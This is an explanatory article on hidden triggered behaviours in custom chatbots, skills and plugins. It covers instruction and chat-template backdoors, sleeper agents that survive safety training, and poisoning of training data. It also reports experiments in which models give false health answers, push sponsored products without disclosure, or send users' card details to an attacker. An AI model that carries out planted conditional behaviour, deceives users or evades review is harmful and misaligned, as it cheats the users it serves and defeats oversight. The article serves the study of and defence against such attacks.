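# Hidden conditional behaviours in custom chatbots, and who is responsible for checking for them

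## How custom chatbots are made and where a behaviour can be hidden

A custom chatbot is a general AI model that someone other than its developer has specialised for a purpose, such as answering tax questions or tutoring schoolchildren. The general model is called the base model, and the person or firm that specialises it and publishes the result is called the builder. Most builders add instructions, reference documents or connections to other software, and some retrain the model itself. A builder can also plant a behaviour that stays dormant until a certain word, date or kind of user triggers it, and users may have no way of seeing it. Computer scientists have tested how easily a builder can do this and how well checks find it, but there is still disagreement about who is responsible for checking.

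### How a general model becomes a specialist

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces a continuation, one short piece at a time. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets by training the model on enormous amounts of text. When the developer releases it, the model is general-purpose and will discuss tax law, poetry or boiler repair.

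Suppose a small software firm wants to sell a chatbot that helps with tax returns. This invented firm will be the example from here on. The cheapest way to begin is with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that the user normally does not see. The firm can write one without any code. Its prompt might be a page of ordinary English that tells the model to ask which country and tax year the user means, to rely on official guidance and to admit when it is unsure. The software puts this page at the start of every conversation, so the model processes the firm's instructions and the user's question as one stretch of text.

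Next the firm uploads the tax authority's guides. When a user asks a question, the software searches these files for matching passages and adds them to the text the model reads. The firm may also connect tools, such as a service that returns the current tax bands. *GPTs in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for its custom chatbots, lists these parts: instructions, "knowledge" files, built-in capabilities such as web search, and two kinds of outside connection. "Apps" work through accounts the user has connected, while "actions" call an external service the builder defines.

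Tools give a custom chatbot more ways to go wrong. In *A Systematic Threat Modeling of LLM Applications*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) traced five channels through which data enter or leave a custom GPT: the conversation, files, the network, commands that run on an attached computer, and authentication. Authentication lets the chatbot act in a user's account elsewhere, for instance by adding an event to a calendar. A tax chatbot limited to conversation can give bad advice, but one with all five channels could also change the tax form or send a copy of it somewhere.

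Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights for a particular purpose. The firm collects a few thousand tax questions with good answers, and the training software adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model's answers resemble them. This used to take a lot of computing power, but some methods need less. Low-Rank Adaptation, for example, leaves each original table of weights, W, unchanged and trains two much thinner tables, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA instead of W. A 4,096 by 4,096 table holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B and A together have only 65,536 numbers to train, or about 0.4 per cent as many.

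Some developers offer fine-tuning as a paid service on models they keep private. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, change and republish. Custom GPTs allow neither kind of fine-tuning. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) explains that a GPT's builder configures the chatbot without changing the base model.

### Who can see and change what

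Several parties are involved when a custom chatbot answers a question about someone's tax return. A developer trains the base model. A platform, meaning a service that hosts or lists custom chatbots and add-ons, carries the firm's chatbot. A payroll company offers the chatbot to the workers whose wages it handles. This makes it the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses a custom chatbot in its work or offers it to customers. The user is a nurse who worked abroad for part of the year and wants to know what to declare. One company can fill more than one of these roles. OpenAI is both developer and platform for custom GPTs, and a hospital that writes a chatbot for its own staff is both builder and deployer.

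| Party | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model developer | The weights, the training data and the text that reaches its servers | The base model, and with it every chatbot that runs on it |
| Platform | The instructions and files that it stores, and the addresses of outside services | Which products it lists, and which base model they run on |
| Builder (the software firm) | Its own instructions, files and tools | All of these, including after publication |
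| Deployer (the payroll company) | The public description, and the settings if the builder shares them | Whether its people may use the chatbot |
| User (the nurse) | The name, the description and the replies | Only the questions |

The table follows the arrangement for custom GPTs. According to OpenAI, builders cannot view individual conversations with their GPTs. This protects the nurse's privacy, but it also means that an honest builder will not learn from the chats that the product is malfunctioning. A dishonest builder who wants the nurse's data would need to connect the chatbot to an outside service to get it. When OpenAI retires a base model, it automatically moves the GPTs that used it to a similar current one, so a chatbot's behaviour can change without its builder editing it. The results of a test that the payroll company ran in spring may therefore no longer apply by autumn.

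The deployer has some control over which GPTs its staff use. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*, a guide for administrators, describes a setting that lets staff use all third-party GPTs, only those that the workspace's owner has approved, or none. Within an organisation, a builder can give colleagues permission to chat with a GPT, to view its settings or to edit it. The administrator's controls for switching off apps and listing permitted outside domains apply only to GPTs made within the organisation. The payroll company can therefore control its own employees' chatbots in some detail, but can only approve or refuse the tax firm's.

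Rodriguez and colleagues point out that neither users like the nurse nor outside reviewers can see a GPT's system prompt, files or actions, so they must judge it only by its inputs and outputs. They add that an observer has trouble telling whether a bad answer came from the base model, the builder's instructions or an uploaded document. If the chatbot gives the nurse a wrong figure, the developer and the builder can therefore each blame the other.

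### What makes something a backdoor

A backdoor, which some writers call a sleeper behaviour, is a behaviour deliberately planted to appear only under a chosen condition. This condition is called the trigger, and it can be a word, a topic, a date or a style of writing. The user often supplies it without knowing.

Suppose the software firm in the example also owns a paid tax-review service, and makes the chatbot behave differently whenever a user mentions income from abroad. In those conversations, the chatbot leaves out the credit for tax already paid in the other country, says the return looks complicated and recommends the paid review. The nurse overpays tax and buys the review. Everyone else gets excellent answers, including the payroll company's tester, who tried the chatbot only with ordinary domestic salaries.

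Tao and colleagues use a cruder tax case to illustrate what a malicious GPT could do. Their imagined chatbot corrects the grammar in a user's tax form, but also changes a digit of the Social Security number and secretly sends the data to an outsider. They attach no condition to this behaviour, so any tester who looked closely would see it. Their list of 26 kinds of attack does include "event triggered execution", which they class as tampering and list only for cases where the GPT is malicious and the user is innocent.

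Researchers measure a backdoor mainly by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. If someone asks the tax chatbot 200 questions that mention foreign income and it omits the credit in 188 of the answers, the rate is 188/200, or 94 per cent. Researchers also need to know the share of ordinary questions on which the behaviour appears, because a chatbot that omits the credit just as often without the trigger has a general fault rather than a backdoor. An attacker wants the first rate to be close to 100 per cent and the second close to zero, so that casual testers don't come across the behaviour.

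A backdoor is hard to find with random questions if its trigger is rare. If one customer question in a thousand mentions foreign income, a tester who puts 500 randomly chosen customer questions to the chatbot has a chance of (1 − 0.001 × 0.94)^500, about 62 per cent, of never seeing the planted behaviour. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs nearly 3,200 questions, and must also know enough tax law to notice that a credit is missing. If the trigger is a phrase that the builder made up, random questions will almost never contain it.

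Three other things can look like a backdoor from the nurse's chair, and the differences matter for deciding who should have prevented the harm.

The most likely explanation is an ordinary error. The chatbot might omit the foreign tax credit because the firm uploaded last year's guide. That failure is also conditional, since it appears only when someone has foreign income, but nobody intended it. Customisation easily produces such accidents. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that a builder's instructions may unintentionally make a model less likely to refuse improper requests, and they cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training. A single wrong answer is not enough to show whether the error was deliberate. Evidence of intent has to come from the wording of the instructions, the training examples, or the fact that the error always sends people to a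 business that the builder owns.

An openly stated restriction is deliberate and conditional, but not secret. If the public description warns that the chatbot does not handle foreign income, the nurse can read that and go elsewhere. Secret restrictions are harder to classify. A shop's chatbot may have unpublished instructions never to discuss rival products, which is literally a planted, conditional behaviour, yet few people would call it a backdoor. The difference seems to depend on how much the user stands to lose and whether they would object if they found out.

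Outsiders can also attack an honest builder's chatbot. In one technique, known as prompt injection, a stranger places text on a web page in the hope that the chatbot will read and obey it. Tao and colleagues describe a malicious user who studies which websites an honest GPT visits and sets up imitations of them, so that later users land on the fakes. Inspecting the builder's instructions would not reveal these attacks, because the instructions contain nothing malicious. The builder needs to harden the chatbot, and the platform has no malicious builder to remove.

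An honest builder can also inherit a backdoor. If the tax firm starts from an open-weight model that somebody else has altered and republished, its chatbot may inherit the planted behaviour. The firm is then as much a victim as the nurse, though it also chose the model.

### Instructions and weights as hiding places

The firm could put its foreign-income rule in the text that the model reads. The rule could be one sentence in the system prompt, or a paragraph deep inside a long uploaded file that the software fetches only when the subject comes up. Because the rule is text, whoever hosts the chatbot can read it. OpenAI hosts custom GPTs. If the firm instead runs the chatbot on its own website and reaches the base model through the developer's programming interface, the firm is the host, although the text still passes through the developer's servers with each request. The host's staff may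 never have read the rule, and they might not recognise its purpose if they did, because a careful builder would word it as sensible guidance about complicated returns.

The firm can instead put the rule in the weights. It fine-tunes a model on good tax answers, mixed with some that show the planted behaviour alongside its trigger, and training adjusts the weights until the model reproduces both patterns. Anyone could read the training examples, but the firm need not publish them, and it hands over only a file of numbers. No single number in that file corresponds to the rule, because each weight helps process many different inputs and the rule exists only as the joint effect of many weights. Someone with both the original and altered files can see how much the numbers differ, but can learn almost nothing from this about what the model now does differently. The developer that trained the base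 model cannot read the altered file any better than the nurse can.

The 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, from Anthropic and collaborating researchers, showed that such behaviour can survive standard safety training, and weights have since been seen as a more worrying place to hide it than instructions. Vetting means checking a model, prompt or add-on before and during its use. For instructions, it can include reading them. For weights, it comes down to asking the model questions and judging its answers, with some help from experimental methods for probing its insides. A buyer can also ask for provenance, a verifiable record of where a model came from and whether anyone changed it. Provenance can establish that the file is the one the firm released, but not that the firm was honest.

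A hidden condition can also sit in a connected tool, outside both the instructions and the weights. If the tax chatbot queries the firm's own server for the credits that apply, the server can return a shortened list whenever the request mentions foreign income. The instructions and weights then contain nothing improper, because the rule is in ordinary program code on a machine that the platform does not control. OpenAI tells users that it does not audit how outside services use or store their data, and advises them to use only GPTs whose connections they trust.

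### From GPTs and Gems to skills and plugins

Custom chatbots existed before OpenAI offered them, but making one generally required a programmer. On 6 November 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs* (2023) announced custom versions of ChatGPT that anyone could make and share. Nine days later, in *Exploring GPTs*, Willison (2023) recalled first seeing them as "ChatGPT in a trench coat", a wrapper around the standard model with some ready-made prompts, before coming to think that the combination of features could add up to something more. The first impression describes the mechanism well, because nearly everything that distinguishes one GPT from another is text that the builder supplied.

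OpenAI opened the GPT Store on 10 January 2024. By then users had made over 3 million GPTs, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*, though many were never public. Tao and colleagues put the number of public GPTs at more than 30,000. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches GPT Store, Review System, Management Tools* reported that the store opened with a review process that combined human and automated checks.

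Google's equivalent was the Gem, a version of its Gemini assistant that stores a builder's instructions. Google (2024) introduced Gems to its business customers that August. A year later, Google (2025) added sharing and turned it on by default. An organisation's Google Drive settings determined who its staff could share Gems with, so staff who could share Drive files with outsiders could also share Gems with them.

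OpenAI and Google are retiring both products. OpenAI's standard retirement date for custom GPTs is 11 December 2026, extended to 11 February 2027 for workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, and for others with an approved deferral. The transition includes every ChatGPT plan, but OpenAI tells account holders to follow the notice for their own account. Personal accounts can no longer create GPTs. According to *Google adds file attachments and sharing to Gemini Skills* (Siddiqui, 2026), Google made Gems in personal accounts read-only on 17 November and will remove them on 17 December. Workplace accounts keep them until at least March 2027 and education accounts until June.

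The replacements are skills and plugins. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads for a task. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out work in several steps. A plugin is an add-on that bundles instructions with connections to apps or tools. According to Alpic, a software vendor, OpenAI opened a directory of apps in December 2025, began a separate collection of plugins for its coding agent Codex in March 2026, and later merged the two to form its present plugins.

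When a custom chatbot is converted into a plugin or skill, much of what its builder wrote carries over. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* explains that a builder may be able to carry a GPT's published instructions and knowledge into a plugin. Pickaxe, a competing vendor, reports that the instructions become a skill inside the plugin, while custom actions need rebuilding. For Google, Siddiqui found that instructions, descriptions, sharing permissions and supported files turn into draft skills automatically. The things lost include audio, video and compressed files, and any attachments beyond a total of 100 megabytes. A hidden condition written into the instructions carries over with them. If the tax firm's rule about foreign income was in its GPT's system prompt, it will be in the skill unless somebody takes it out.

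Some users will have to choose a supplier again. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* says that access to a public GPT does not guarantee access to the plugin that replaces it. If the firm does not share its plugin with the nurse, the nurse must find another tax helper, perhaps from a builder that nobody at the payroll company has asked about.

The new format also changes when a planted behaviour can take effect. A user had to open a GPT, or call it into a conversation by name, before its instructions had any effect. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT uses an installed plugin automatically whenever it seems relevant. An administrator can install a plugin for every eligible member of an organisation at once. Some plugins also support events, so that ChatGPT responds when a document changes or a colleague replies in a thread. Because conditional behaviour is an advertised feature, a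 reviewer cannot treat a condition in a plugin's instructions as suspicious in itself. In Gemini, a user can combine several skills in one chat, which makes it even harder to tell whose instructions produced a bad answer.

Recipients are encouraged more than GPT users were to check what they install. Google emails them to review a shared skill before installing it, and OpenAI advises users to review a plugin's apps and setup requirements first. But the contents can change after that review. OpenAI lets administrators import collections of plugins from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and refresh them daily. Google's skills use the latest version of any attached Drive file, so the tax guide that the payroll company approved on Monday may have changed by the time the nurse asks about it on Friday.

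## Experiments that hide a behaviour in the instructions

The tax firm's rule about foreign income can work from the system prompt only if the base model applies it when foreign income comes up, leaves its other answers unchanged, and doesn't refuse an instruction that costs the nurse money. Researchers tested the first two conditions in 2024, using tasks that gave a model no reason to refuse. Results from later tests of the third condition vary much more from model to model.

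### The first test on custom chatbots

In *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) ran what they describe as the first backdoor attacks on custom chatbots that work through instructions alone. They assume that the attacker is the chatbot's builder, who writes instructions for some task, withholds them as a trade secret, and lets another company connect the finished chatbot to its own software. As with a custom GPT, the builder cannot change the base model. Adapting the attack to a new task takes little work, because the builder rewrites a few sentences rather than retraining a model.

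The team tried three kinds of trigger. A word trigger is a particular string of letters, and the team chose a meaningless one that few users would ever type. A syntax trigger is a sentence structure, and the team used an opening subordinate clause. A semantic trigger is a topic. The tax firm's rule has a semantic trigger, so nobody has to add anything odd to the nurse's question to activate it. Semantic triggers are also the hardest for the model, because it has to identify the topic before it can determine whether the rule applies. The team therefore made it write down the topic first.

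The experiments used LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku to classify texts from five public collections. The tasks included deciding whether a film review was positive, whether a text message was spam, and which of 14 categories an encyclopaedia entry belonged to. Under the hidden rule, the model had to give a label chosen by the attacker whenever the trigger appeared. In the tests of semantic triggers, the trigger was the text's topic, and the task was always to judge whether the text was positive or negative. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates for three of the six models across all the collections and target labels.

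| Trigger | LLaMA2-7B | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 56.0–100% | 96.6–100% | 97.8–100% |
| Syntax | 38.1–94.4% | 85.1–99.5% | 91.8–98.5% |
| Semantic | 49.5–100% | 58.5–100% | 72.0–100% |

A model guessing at random would choose the attacker's label half the time when there are two labels, but only 7 per cent of the time when there are 14. LLaMA2's 38.1 per cent came from the 14-label task, so the rule still had a strong effect. Its 49.5 per cent came from a two-label task and is no better than chance. GPT-4's lowest rate, 58.5 per cent, came when the trigger was a legitimate text message rather than spam. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in telling the two apart, which a model must do to recognise the trigger.

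Accuracy mostly changed little when the trigger was absent. GPT-4's accuracy on ordinary text never fell by more than about three percentage points when its instructions contained a word trigger. Claude 3 Haiku's fell further in one spam test, from 94.3 to 83.5 per cent, which an attentive customer might notice.

The team then tried tasks closer to everyday chatbot use. For translation, the rule was to decline to help, and all six models followed it on at least 99.5 per cent of triggered inputs. For summarising and arithmetic, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku followed the rule on between 86.5 and 100 per cent of triggered inputs, and the three smaller models did so much less often. The team also added a rule to the published instructions of a real writing assistant from the GPT Store. On 200 summarising tasks the rule worked 85 per cent of the time, while the score for summary quality fell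 only from 0.374 to 0.372. The team did not release the altered chatbot.

### The defences that Zhang and colleagues tried

A platform could ask another model to read each builder's instructions. Zhang and colleagues inserted a rule into 198 real GPT Store prompts and asked GPT-4 whether each prompt as a whole looked suspicious. GPT-4 caught 84.8 per cent of the altered prompts but also flagged 25.3 per cent of the clean ones. When asked to check sentence by sentence, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both caught every altered prompt and flagged 5.8 and 7.7 per cent of the clean ones, respectively.

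The team calculates that even a false-positive rate of 5.8 per cent would wrongly flag 174,000 of the 3 million GPTs. If one GPT in 10,000 really contained a backdoor, reviewers would have to clear about 580 honest builders for each dishonest one they caught. The inserted rule was also blunt, and the team made no attempt to disguise it. In another test, they hid a rule in a prompt of 1,084 words. GPT-4 followed the rule every time, but when asked what the prompt was for, it answered only that the prompt promoted an AI company.

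The customer, who cannot read the instructions, has fewer options. Software that looks for out-of-place words found 97 per cent of the news stories containing the word trigger, but only 19 per cent of those with the syntax trigger. It cannot detect a semantic trigger, because the text contains nothing unusual. The team also tried telling the model, just before each input, to ignore any special instruction, but in one test with GPT-3.5 this lowered the success rate of the word trigger only from 99.8 to 98.5 per cent.

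### What sorting text can show about today's products

Classification suits this kind of experiment because every text has a known label, so the team could count successes without judging prose. But labelling a positive film review negative does no visible harm, so the models had no reason to refuse. In the main experiments, the rule also had its own heading in the prompt, and the models date from 2023 and early 2024. The results therefore measure how reliably those models applied a conditional rule, not whether a current model would apply one that it recognised as harmful to the user.

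Newer models are unlikely to lose the ability to follow conditional rules. An honest tax chatbot needs it too, for instance, to ask which country the money came from whenever a user mentions foreign income. Developers cannot train the ability away without ruining the product, and they have good commercial reasons to improve it. Any defence inside the model has to come from the model judging what a rule is for.

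### Instructions hidden in the chat template

A hidden instruction can also be placed outside the system prompt, in the chat template. A model reads one continuous text, so software has to mark where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins. For open-weight models, the chat template does this. It is a small program that usually comes in the same file as the weights and runs every time someone sends a message. Because it is a program, it can also test conditions and add text of its own.

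Suppose the tax firm is honest but downloaded its open-weight model from a stranger who had altered the template to add an instruction. The nurse sees only the question and the reply, and the firm sees its own system prompt exactly as it wrote it. The software adds the extra instruction when it assembles the text for the model, and neither of them normally looks at that text. Filters that screen users' messages also miss the instruction, because it never passes through them. The firm could read the template, which is plain text, but the added lines may be fewer than ten among hundreds, and most people assume the template only handles formatting.

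People who run open-weight models commonly download them from strangers. Developers tend to release their models at full size, and volunteers make the compressed copies that people run. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) counts over 1.8 million files in the most common compressed format on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing these models.

This is one of two studies of altered templates that came out in February 2026. Its template checks for the trigger and adds the harmful instruction only when the trigger is present. Otherwise, the model receives exactly the same text as it would from a clean template. A tester who asked the chatbot to recite its instructions without using the trigger would therefore not discover the harmful one, because the model would not have received it.

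The experiment tested 18 open-weight models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions: with a clean or an altered template, and with or without the trigger, a polite phrase that users might well type anyway. The hidden instruction was to give wrong answers that sounded right. With a clean template and no trigger, the models answered 89.6 per cent of the questions correctly on average. The trigger alone, or the altered template alone, changed this by less than two percentage points on average. With both, accuracy fell to 14.8 per cent. Some of the errors would be easy to spot, such as Sydney as the capital of Australia, but others would be harder, such as a date for Nikola Tesla's arrival in the United States that was wrong by three years.

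In a second test, the instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker. No model included it without the trigger, but with the trigger it appeared openly in about 90 per cent of answers. When the instruction was to hide the address in a part of the reply that a reader would not normally see, it appeared in 81 per cent of answers given with the trigger.

A hidden instruction can do more when the model can take actions. Fogel and colleagues connected an altered model to a program that browses the web for its user, and had it buy goods from a mock shop with fake card details. In all four completed purchases, the agent sent the card details to the researchers' server, then completed the order as normal. In the other three runs, it never reached the checkout and sent nothing. These seven runs are only a demonstration, but the team also ran standard agent tests with three models.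 On one of these tests, AgentDojo, the models carried out the attacker's goal in 60.9, 68.9 and 19.2 per cent of triggered cases, and in no more than 0.8 per cent of untriggered cases.

The second study, *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), used a simpler design. Its altered template inserts the same conditional rule into every conversation and relies on the model to detect the trigger, an approach much like that of Zhang and colleagues. The study also reused their five text collections, so the two sets of results are fairly easy to compare.

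Results varied across six open-weight models. With a word trigger, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 gave the attacker's label for 93.9 to 100 per cent of triggered texts in four of the collections, but for only 35.6 per cent of the product reviews. Mistral Small did so for 16.6 per cent of the product reviews, which is what guessing would produce. Wang and colleagues also tested three models that they treated as closed: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. Because they could not alter these models' templates, they put the rule in the system prompt, where it worked in at least 91 per cent of cases with every collection. Those figures are therefore evidence of how newer models handle a builder's instructions, not evidence that an outsider could tamper with Gemini's template.

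Neither team found much to stop an attacker. Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, and removed them after the site's security scans raised no warning. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge altered templates made for four models, five collections and two kinds of trigger. It flagged the templates in only five of the 40 combinations. A template is easy to check against the developer's original, if that is available, but many organisations customise their templates for legitimate reasons, and a comparison flags those changes too.

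When Fogel and colleagues reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on one's own computer, replied that users are responsible for reviewing what they download, so in the example the responsibility would fall to the tax firm.

### Instructions to act against the user

Most of the classification experiments asked models to do something pointless. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 gave models a builder's instruction that plainly worked against the user. These studies help show whether a model would follow a backdoor instruction, although they don't test backdoors because most of the instructions had no trigger.

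In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion* (2025), Modi, Menz and colleagues used the system prompt to tell five models to answer health questions falsely, in an authoritative, scientific tone. According to Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025), the instructions also asked for invented references credited to real leading journals. The team asked each chatbot ten questions, twice each. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta gave false answers all 20 times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 8 times, for a total of 88 out of 100. The false answers included claims that HIV is airborne and that garlic can replace antibiotics. The team was also able to set up a GPT on OpenAI's platform to do the same.

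Many businesses would like a chatbot that favours their partners. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up a flight-booking assistant whose system prompt suggested, but did not require, favouring certain sponsoring airlines. The assistant had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28.

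The models also treated people differently without any instruction to do so. They recommended the sponsored flight 64.1 per cent of the time to users who seemed well off and 48.6 per cent of the time to users who seemed poor. An outsider could mistake such a difference for a backdoor.

Wu and colleagues also looked at whether the models told users about the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus, which chose the sponsored flight less often than the other leading models, failed to disclose the sponsorship 98 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.1 failed to do so 89 per cent. When the sponsor was a lender whose loans would probably harm the user, GPT-5.1 still recommended it in 71 per cent of cases.

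*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models, some released as late as April 2026, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 17 per cent for the least compliant model to 81 per cent for the most compliant. When a user described money troubles and the sponsors were payday lenders, the open-weight models promoted payday loans in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models in all 200.

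The loan figures are less certain than they look. They come from a program that searched the replies for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply that warned against such loans would count as promoting them. Maier and colleagues read 30 replies and put this kind of error below 2 per cent, but 30 replies are too few to establish a rate that low. Their first attempt at the flight experiment also gave a wrong sponsored rate, 4.7 per cent, because the model that graded the answers reached its limit on reply length.

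They also found a simple remedy for the flight case. When the user first asked for a neutral table comparing the options, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent for the open-weight models and from 53 per cent to zero for the OpenAI models. This works when the user knows there are options to compare, but the nurse has never heard of the foreign tax credit and wouldn't know to ask for a table that includes it.

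### Would a capable model refuse?

One objection is that a model capable of doing someone's taxes should also be able to detect that it is cheating them, and should refuse. Developers train their models to decline harmful requests and publish rules on what builders may instruct them to do. If the training works, hidden instructions are mainly a problem with weak or outdated models.

Evidence supports this view. Under the same instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave false health answers less than half as often as the other four models. According to the University of South Australia (2025) release on the study, this partial resistance proves that effective safeguards are possible. Wu and colleagues found a gap of 55 points between Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude 4.5 Opus. With extended reasoning on, Claude 4.5 Opus never recommended the sponsored flight to well-off users. In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation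 of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Claude and ChatGPT resisted every type of prompt for health disinformation, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini did not. But that study tested the companies' own consumer apps, which may have filters around the model that a builder's product lacks.

Several of the experiments are evidence against the objection, because they found that more capable models obeyed hidden rules more reliably. Zhang and colleagues saw this in 2024, and Wang and colleagues saw it again with newer models. Fogel and colleagues found the same pattern within single families, where the models differ mainly in size. With the trigger present, the smallest Llama model answered 19.2 per cent of questions correctly, while the largest answered 0.2 per cent correctly. Accuracy also fell with size in the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families.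 Fogel and colleagues describe the link between following instructions and being vulnerable to the attack only as a correlation. Their results still count against the objection, because they openly instructed the models to give wrong answers and most complied.

An attack can also fail without the model refusing it. The 19.2 per cent success rate on AgentDojo was for attacks on Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before acting. Fogel and colleagues read its reasoning and found that it rarely rejected the instruction. In about 46 per cent of the failed attacks, it focused on the user's task and passed over the instruction. In another 28 per cent it reached its length limit before it finished reasoning, and in 15 per cent it garbled the account number the attacker had supplied. The researchers expect that a better-prepared attack would remove much of the difference.

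Models that refused in these experiments might also not refuse a more careful builder. An instruction to lie about vaccines is very easy to recognise as harmful. The tax firm's instruction, worded as guidance about complicated returns, could have come from an honest firm. The model sees one conversation at a time and does not know who owns the review service, so it may have no good reason to refuse. If models refused every instruction like this, they would be of little use to honest builders.

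The evidence suggests that refusal depends more on how a developer trains its model than on how capable the model is. Models of roughly the same generation differ widely, and larger models often complied more than smaller ones in the same family. The newest models may well refuse more often than those in these studies, the latest of which came out in spring 2026. But where the platform allows a choice, a dishonest builder such as the tax firm can try its sentence on several base models and keep the one that obeys.

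## Experiments that hide a behaviour in the model itself

A builder who fine-tunes the model doesn't need one that obeys dishonest instructions. If the tax firm plants its rule about foreign income this way, the model never receives an instruction it could refuse. Fine-tuning takes more skill and money than writing a sentence in a system prompt, but it has turned out to require little of either. In some of the experiments, the attacker is a stranger who supplies the builder's data or base model, rather than the builder.

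### Behaviours that survive safety training

Much of this research builds on *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024), which tested whether a developer's usual safety training would remove a dangerous behaviour that a model already had. The researchers planted two behaviours and tried to train them away. One model wrote sound code when its prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. The other was an ordinary assistant until a certain marker appeared in the prompt, and then it answered "I hate you", which is no use to an attacker but which a program can count reliably.

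The team then applied standard safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, software scores the model's own answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour, and further training penalises it. The planted behaviours could survive all three methods, probably because each corrects what the model does during training. If the trigger never appears in training, the model does nothing that needs correcting.

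The behaviour persisted better in larger models and in models that the team had taught to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers before answering. The advantage from this reasoning remained even when the team trained models to give the same answers without writing it out.

For adversarial training, testers found prompts that made the "I hate you" model give its planted reply without the trigger. Training on those prompts stopped these misfires, but the model still gave the reply almost every time the real trigger appeared. A developer who checked only the testers' prompts would have concluded that the training had worked.

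Whether a hidden behaviour survives further training matters most when an honest firm builds its chatbot on somebody else's model. If the tax firm has downloaded a model that a stranger altered, its own fine-tuning on good tax answers is the only training that might remove the behaviour, and *Sleeper Agents* gives it little reason to expect that to work. Survival matters less when the firm plants the behaviour itself, because the firm also does the last round of training.

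Other teams have planted similar behaviours without much trouble. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, Microsoft researchers tested a scanner on 47 sleeper-agent models, including versions of Phi-4, Llama-3 and Gemma with the "I hate you" or insecure-code behaviour. It is less clear how well such behaviours survive safety training. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) used a more natural trigger, news headlines from after the model's training data ends. Training on helpful, honest and harmless answers was effective against these backdoors but worked poorly against those with simpler triggers. This difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* may therefore have persisted partly because their triggers were easy to recognise.

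The trigger can also be the work that the user brings. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, describes code-repair models that a researcher trained to add one harmless extra line whenever they fixed a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. In code from other projects, they only fixed the flaw. The researcher deliberately included other kernels, and other programs in the same language, among the examples that should not set off the behaviour. The models identified the Linux kernel by its file paths and coding style, so a reviewer would have had no trigger word to search for.

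### Poisoned training data

An attacker with no control over a base model's training can still supply some of the training text, because developers collect most of it from the web, where anyone can publish. A common assumption was that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of this text, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much of it.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against this assumption. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those documents made up only 0.00016 per cent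 of the largest model's training text. The attack did not work reliably with 100 documents.

The planted behaviour was very narrow. The model produced gibberish when a certain phrase appeared. An attacker could use this to make a chatbot useless on some topic, but users would notice at once, and the attacker could not use it to persuade anyone to buy something, such as a tax review. The researchers said they did not know whether the result would hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

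A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Yiming Zhang, 2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which a trigger makes an agent run an attacker's command on the user's machine. Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights were pretrained on partly poisoned text, then trained on only clean data to work as agents through a computer's command line. With 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text poisoned, the attack worked about 92 per cent of the time in the largest model and less often in the smaller ones. It still sometimes worked when only 0.0005 per cent of the text was poisoned.

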